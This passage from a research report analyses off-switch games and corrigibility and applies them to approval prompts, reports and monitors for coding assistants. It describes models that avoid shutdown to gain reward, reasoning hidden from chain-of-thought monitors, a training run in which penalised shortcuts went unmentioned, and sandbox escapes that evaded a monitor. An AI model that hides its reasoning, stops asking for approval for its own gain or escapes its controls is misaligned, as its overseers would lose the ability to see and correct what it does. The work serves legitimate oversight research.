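*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises a more general objection to rewarding compliance. In its example, an AI system must cross a tile to reach a target, and crossing may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designer does nothing, the system ignores requests. If the designer penalises ignoring them, it detours to press the button. If the designer rewards accepting them, it crosses the tile repeatedly to trigger more. Penalising the button as well would work here, but in a more complex setting nobody could list every way of blocking a request.

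This applies only partly to Nayebi's assistant, which earns its reward for waiting whether or not the human then shuts it down. In a single round, it has nothing to gain by provoking a shutdown. Over many rounds, it has an incentive to avoid shutdown, since each further round brings another reward for waiting. The switch-access utility covers any method of disabling the switch, listed or not, but only if the assistant's learned estimate of whether the switch works is accurate.

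Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter priority, in which no amount of task value can outweigh a shutdown instruction. Nayebi's finite weights achieve this only while task payoffs stay within the bound B. In Benavoli and colleagues' scheme, shutting down is good if the human has ordered it and bad if she has told the system to stay on. They find this rule simple to state but hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

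Hudson's own solution lets the system refuse updates without losing any reward, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to block them another way. Training then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the system refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The system chooses the action it would have chosen anyway, but accepts the update. Accepting doesn't reduce its reward, because the reward covers only the current action. This works for almost any goal, including one that the human doesn't share. It doesn't discourage other ways of blocking updates that lose no reward, so designers would have to ensure that disrupting the update channel loses the system at least a little.

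## What the models imply for the design of oversight channels

A company that deploys an AI assistant has to decide when the assistant must ask for approval, what it reports to the user and how the user can stop it. The theorems about off-switch games bear on each of these choices, but most describe the best pair of policies for two players who share a payoff. Those conditions rarely hold for real approval prompts and activity logs. Data from deployed systems therefore mostly show which assumptions fail, and several of the links drawn below between model and product are only analogies.

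### Counting requests

The results of Garber and colleagues imply that, when the human and the assistant share a payoff and play optimally, a drop in how often the assistant asks for approval isn't enough to tell a developer that something is wrong. Requests can become rarer because the human has learned more (Proposition 4.9) or because the assistant has gained a message (Proposition 5.7), and in both cases the payoff can't fall. They can also become rarer because the assistant has lost information (Proposition 4.11), and then the payoff can't rise.

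A better measure is how much the pair loses compared with a pair that pooled everything both players saw. In the file deletion game, such a pair would earn 2. An assistant that always asks but can't explain what it has found loses 1 of that. One that runs legacy code at once loses only 1/4, although it asks half as often. A developer could estimate the loss by sampling finished actions, including those the assistant took without asking, and giving a reviewer both the assistant's log and the user's account. The sample would need extra high-stakes actions, because a few rare ones can account for most of the possible harm.

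Usage data also show why one rate is not enough to judge oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but people also interrupt more on complex tasks, which experienced users may set more often. Neither rate measures how much harm users failed to prevent.

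### What makes a request informative

The human can learn something from a request only if the assistant asks selectively and she knows in which situations it asks. Tong therefore recommends designing interfaces that make requests either credible or scarce enough to be informative. The result supporting this recommendation assumes that the human and the assistant share the same payoff.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, and that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits.

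If the assistant asks about everything and nearly everything is safe, a rational user would approve nearly everything, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled experiment in the same article gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and in each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

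The off-switch models don't predict this. The human in these models may lack information or ignore what a request implies, but she always uses what she sees, and here the danger was visible in the text of the prompt. The decline over a session is a failure of attention, which the models could represent only as a payoff penalty or an error rate.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode uses this classifier in place of most prompts. Safe actions go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

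A request for approval is much more informative when it follows a flag than when it is routine. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones. The 89% comes from the study, and the other figures are assumed. If the user were prompted only for flagged commands, she would see about 11 prompts per 1,000 commands, and about 8% of them would concern dangerous commands, compared with 0.1% if she were prompted for every command. She would not see the dangerous commands that the filter missed, but prompting only for flagged commands would still stop more dangerous commands than the testers did if she refused more than about 15% of the dangerous ones she was shown.

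The testers added very little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. But the testers were working in a prepared environment and not on their own projects, so they had no private knowledge to contribute, unlike the user in the file deletion game, who alone knows her version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts that ask for something only the user knows. Plans may be closer to that kind of prompt, since they concern what the user wants done, and this could be one reason why users reject so many more of them.

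Anthropic sells the product it tested, and auto mode's remaining errors matter. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. Even Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Summaries and full reports

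If the assistant can report everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits for the human (Corollary 5.6). A short summary can't lower the best payoff (Theorem 5.4), but it can make the assistant wait less often than it would with no channel at all (Proposition 5.7). These results assume that the human and the assistant share a payoff, that sending messages doesn't reduce it, and that both know what each message means.

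A report can be short and still be complete for this purpose, as long as it gives the right answer for each thing the human might know. For example, "Safe on version 2.0 only" helps her more than an accurate description of what the program does. Leaving a distinction out of a summary does harm only when it would have changed her answer.

For current systems, the fullest report is often the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. This text is becoming less useful for oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. It is the technical report behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026.

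*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

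OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the same two abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. Better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

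The models can describe this change only by analogy. If an AI can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text works like an observation, because the overseer sees part of the process. If the AI can solve the problem without them and can choose what to write, the text works more like cheap talk, which is only as reliable as the sender's reasons for making it accurate.

Developers can damage those reasons by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

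| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the solutions got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

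The file deletion game shows a similar incentive. Suppose the assistant reports the type of code and loses p from its payoff whenever it reports modern code. Asking about modern code with a true report is then worth 5/2 − p, and running it without asking is worth 0. Once p is more than 5/2, the assistant does better not to ask, unless it has some other way to tell the user what the code is. Falsely reporting "legacy" would be worth −5/2, so the assistant wouldn't lie either. The Google run doesn't test this prediction, because it had no off switch and no user waiting to decide. In both cases, though, the reward depended on what the model disclosed as well as on what it did.

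### Who should receive extra information

A developer that adds a new log or sensor can show its output to the user, the assistant or both. If the user and the assistant share a payoff and play optimally, none of these choices can lower it (Theorem 4.7). If the user is assistant-unaware, showing the output only to the assistant is safer, because giving the user extra information can lower the payoff (Proposition 6.3b).

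This advice depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant and the user share a payoff. An assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask her anything (Proposition 4.3). That is convenient if they have the same goals, but a developer who doubts that they do has a reason to leave some decisions to the user and to give her the information to make them.

In current coding assistants, much of the information flows to the assistant. Anthropic, which had Claude classify the cases, reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, 35% of the stops are to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to get missing credentials or access. Only 11% are to get approval before an action, which is the only kind of request in the basic off-switch game. When people interrupt Claude Code, their most common reason (32%) is to supply missing technical context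 or corrections. Many of these exchanges resemble the variant of the file deletion game in which the user reports her software version and the assistant then decides.

### An assistant that gains whenever the code runs

All of this advice needs checking for an assistant whose payoff differs from the user's. The numbers below are an illustration computed for this report from the file deletion payoffs, not a published result. Suppose the assistant receives the user's payoff plus a private bonus β whenever the code runs, whoever made the decision. Training that rewards finished tasks might produce a bonus like this. The assistant can send a one-bit report, and the user knows about the bonus.

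If the assistant asks about legacy code and reports it truthfully, the user approves half the time. Asking is then worth 3/2 + β/2 to the assistant, and running the code at once is worth 1 + β, so it stops asking once β is more than 1. For modern code, asking is worth 5/2 + β/2 and running the code at once is worth β, so it stops asking once β is more than 5. Each threshold equals the loss that the user's refusal prevents, so as the bonus grows, the assistant stops asking about the milder harm first.

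Whenever the AI asks, it still reports truthfully. Either label gets approval half the time, so a false label would earn the same expected bonus as a true one, but the code would then run only where it fails.

The next table gives the user's expected payoff under four designs. In designs that require approval, the assistant can still switch itself off but can't run code on its own.

| Bonus β | Free to act, with report | Needs approval, with report | Free to act, no report | Needs approval, no report |
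|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2 | 2 | 7/4 | 5/4 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 7/4 | 2 | 7/4 | 1 |
| Above 5 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a free assistant, the report stops helping once the bonus passes 1, because the assistant no longer asks in the cases where the report would have mattered. Having the user report her version to the assistant wouldn't help either. The assistant would run legacy code on version 2.0 once β passed 1 and modern code on version 1.0 once β passed 5, so the payoffs would be the same as in the first column. The direction of reporting matters only when the assistant needs approval, in which case only the assistant's report to the user keeps the payoff at 2.

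Unless the conflict is severe (β above 5), the user does better to let the assistant act freely than to require approval without a report, because she makes poor decisions about legacy code. An assistant with a small bonus switches itself off on legacy code to prevent her mistake, while one with a larger bonus asks anyway.

The payoff of 2 also assumes that she reviews programs attentively. Suppose she approved every program that works, but refused failing programs only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Her payoff with a full report and required approval would drop from 2 to about 0.70, not much more than the 1/2 she would get if everything ran.

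The illustration makes the rate of requests look even less useful as a measure of safety. A bonus of β changes the decision to ask exactly as much as a request cost of β/2 would for an assistant with no bonus. A developer who sees only that the assistant has stopped asking about legacy code can't tell whether it is saving the user's time or pursuing a reward of its own.

### Delegation and vetoes in economics

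Economists have long studied when someone in charge should let a better-informed subordinate decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares handing over the decision with asking for a report and then deciding. Handing it over is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

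The two columns without a report show a similar pattern, since the user's veto lowers her payoff until the bonus passes 5. With a report, the pattern disappears and required approval is at least as good for every β, for two reasons. First, the user has her own private information, so her veto adds something the assistant couldn't supply. Second, the conflict doesn't make the report less accurate, whereas it makes reports vaguer in the Crawford and Sobel model on which Dessein builds.

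Accurate reports depend on both labels being approved equally often. Suppose legacy code worked slowly on version 2.0, for a payoff of +1 instead of −1. The user would then approve anything labelled legacy on either version. An assistant with modern code would get β by labelling it falsely and 5/2 + β/2 by labelling it truthfully, so it would lie if β exceeded 5. The user could then no longer rely on the label and would decide by her version alone, which would lower her payoff with required approval from 9/4 to 3/2. A developer can look for this danger by checking its records for a kind of report that is approved much more often than the others.

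*Accept or Reject* analyses a choice between accepting and rejecting a project, much like the choice in the off-switch game. A biased adviser can get some bad projects accepted by recommending them along with enough good ones, and a more biased adviser gets more of them accepted. If the person deciding has no information of her own, the informative equilibrium has the same outcome as letting the adviser decide. An approval prompt for someone who knows nothing relevant may therefore make her responsible for the decision without changing the outcome.

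### Controls that stop the assistant

Required approval protects the user only if the assistant can't get around it. The off-switch models assume this. In them, an assistant that waits leaves the switch working, and one designed to require approval can't act without it. AISI's tests suggest that developers should check this assumption. Its researchers told AI models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning.

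凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the models were following instructions, the test measured their ability to escape. It gives no evidence about whether they would have a reason to, which is what the game with a private bonus examines, assuming they are able.

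Users can also stop many real actions halfway or reverse them, which the models don't allow. Suppose she could undo legacy code at no loss whenever it failed on version 2.0. An assistant that ran legacy code at once and asked about modern code would then earn her 2 instead of 7/4, even without a report. This is as much as she would get if it reported and asked every time. The undo button wouldn't help with modern code, which crashes her computer.

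Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Auto mode's classifier concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This resembles the policy of asking only about modern code, though the developer chose the rule and the assistant didn't work it out from a shared payoff. The rule also relies on the user noticing a failure in time to reverse it, which she may not do if only the assistant can see what went wrong.
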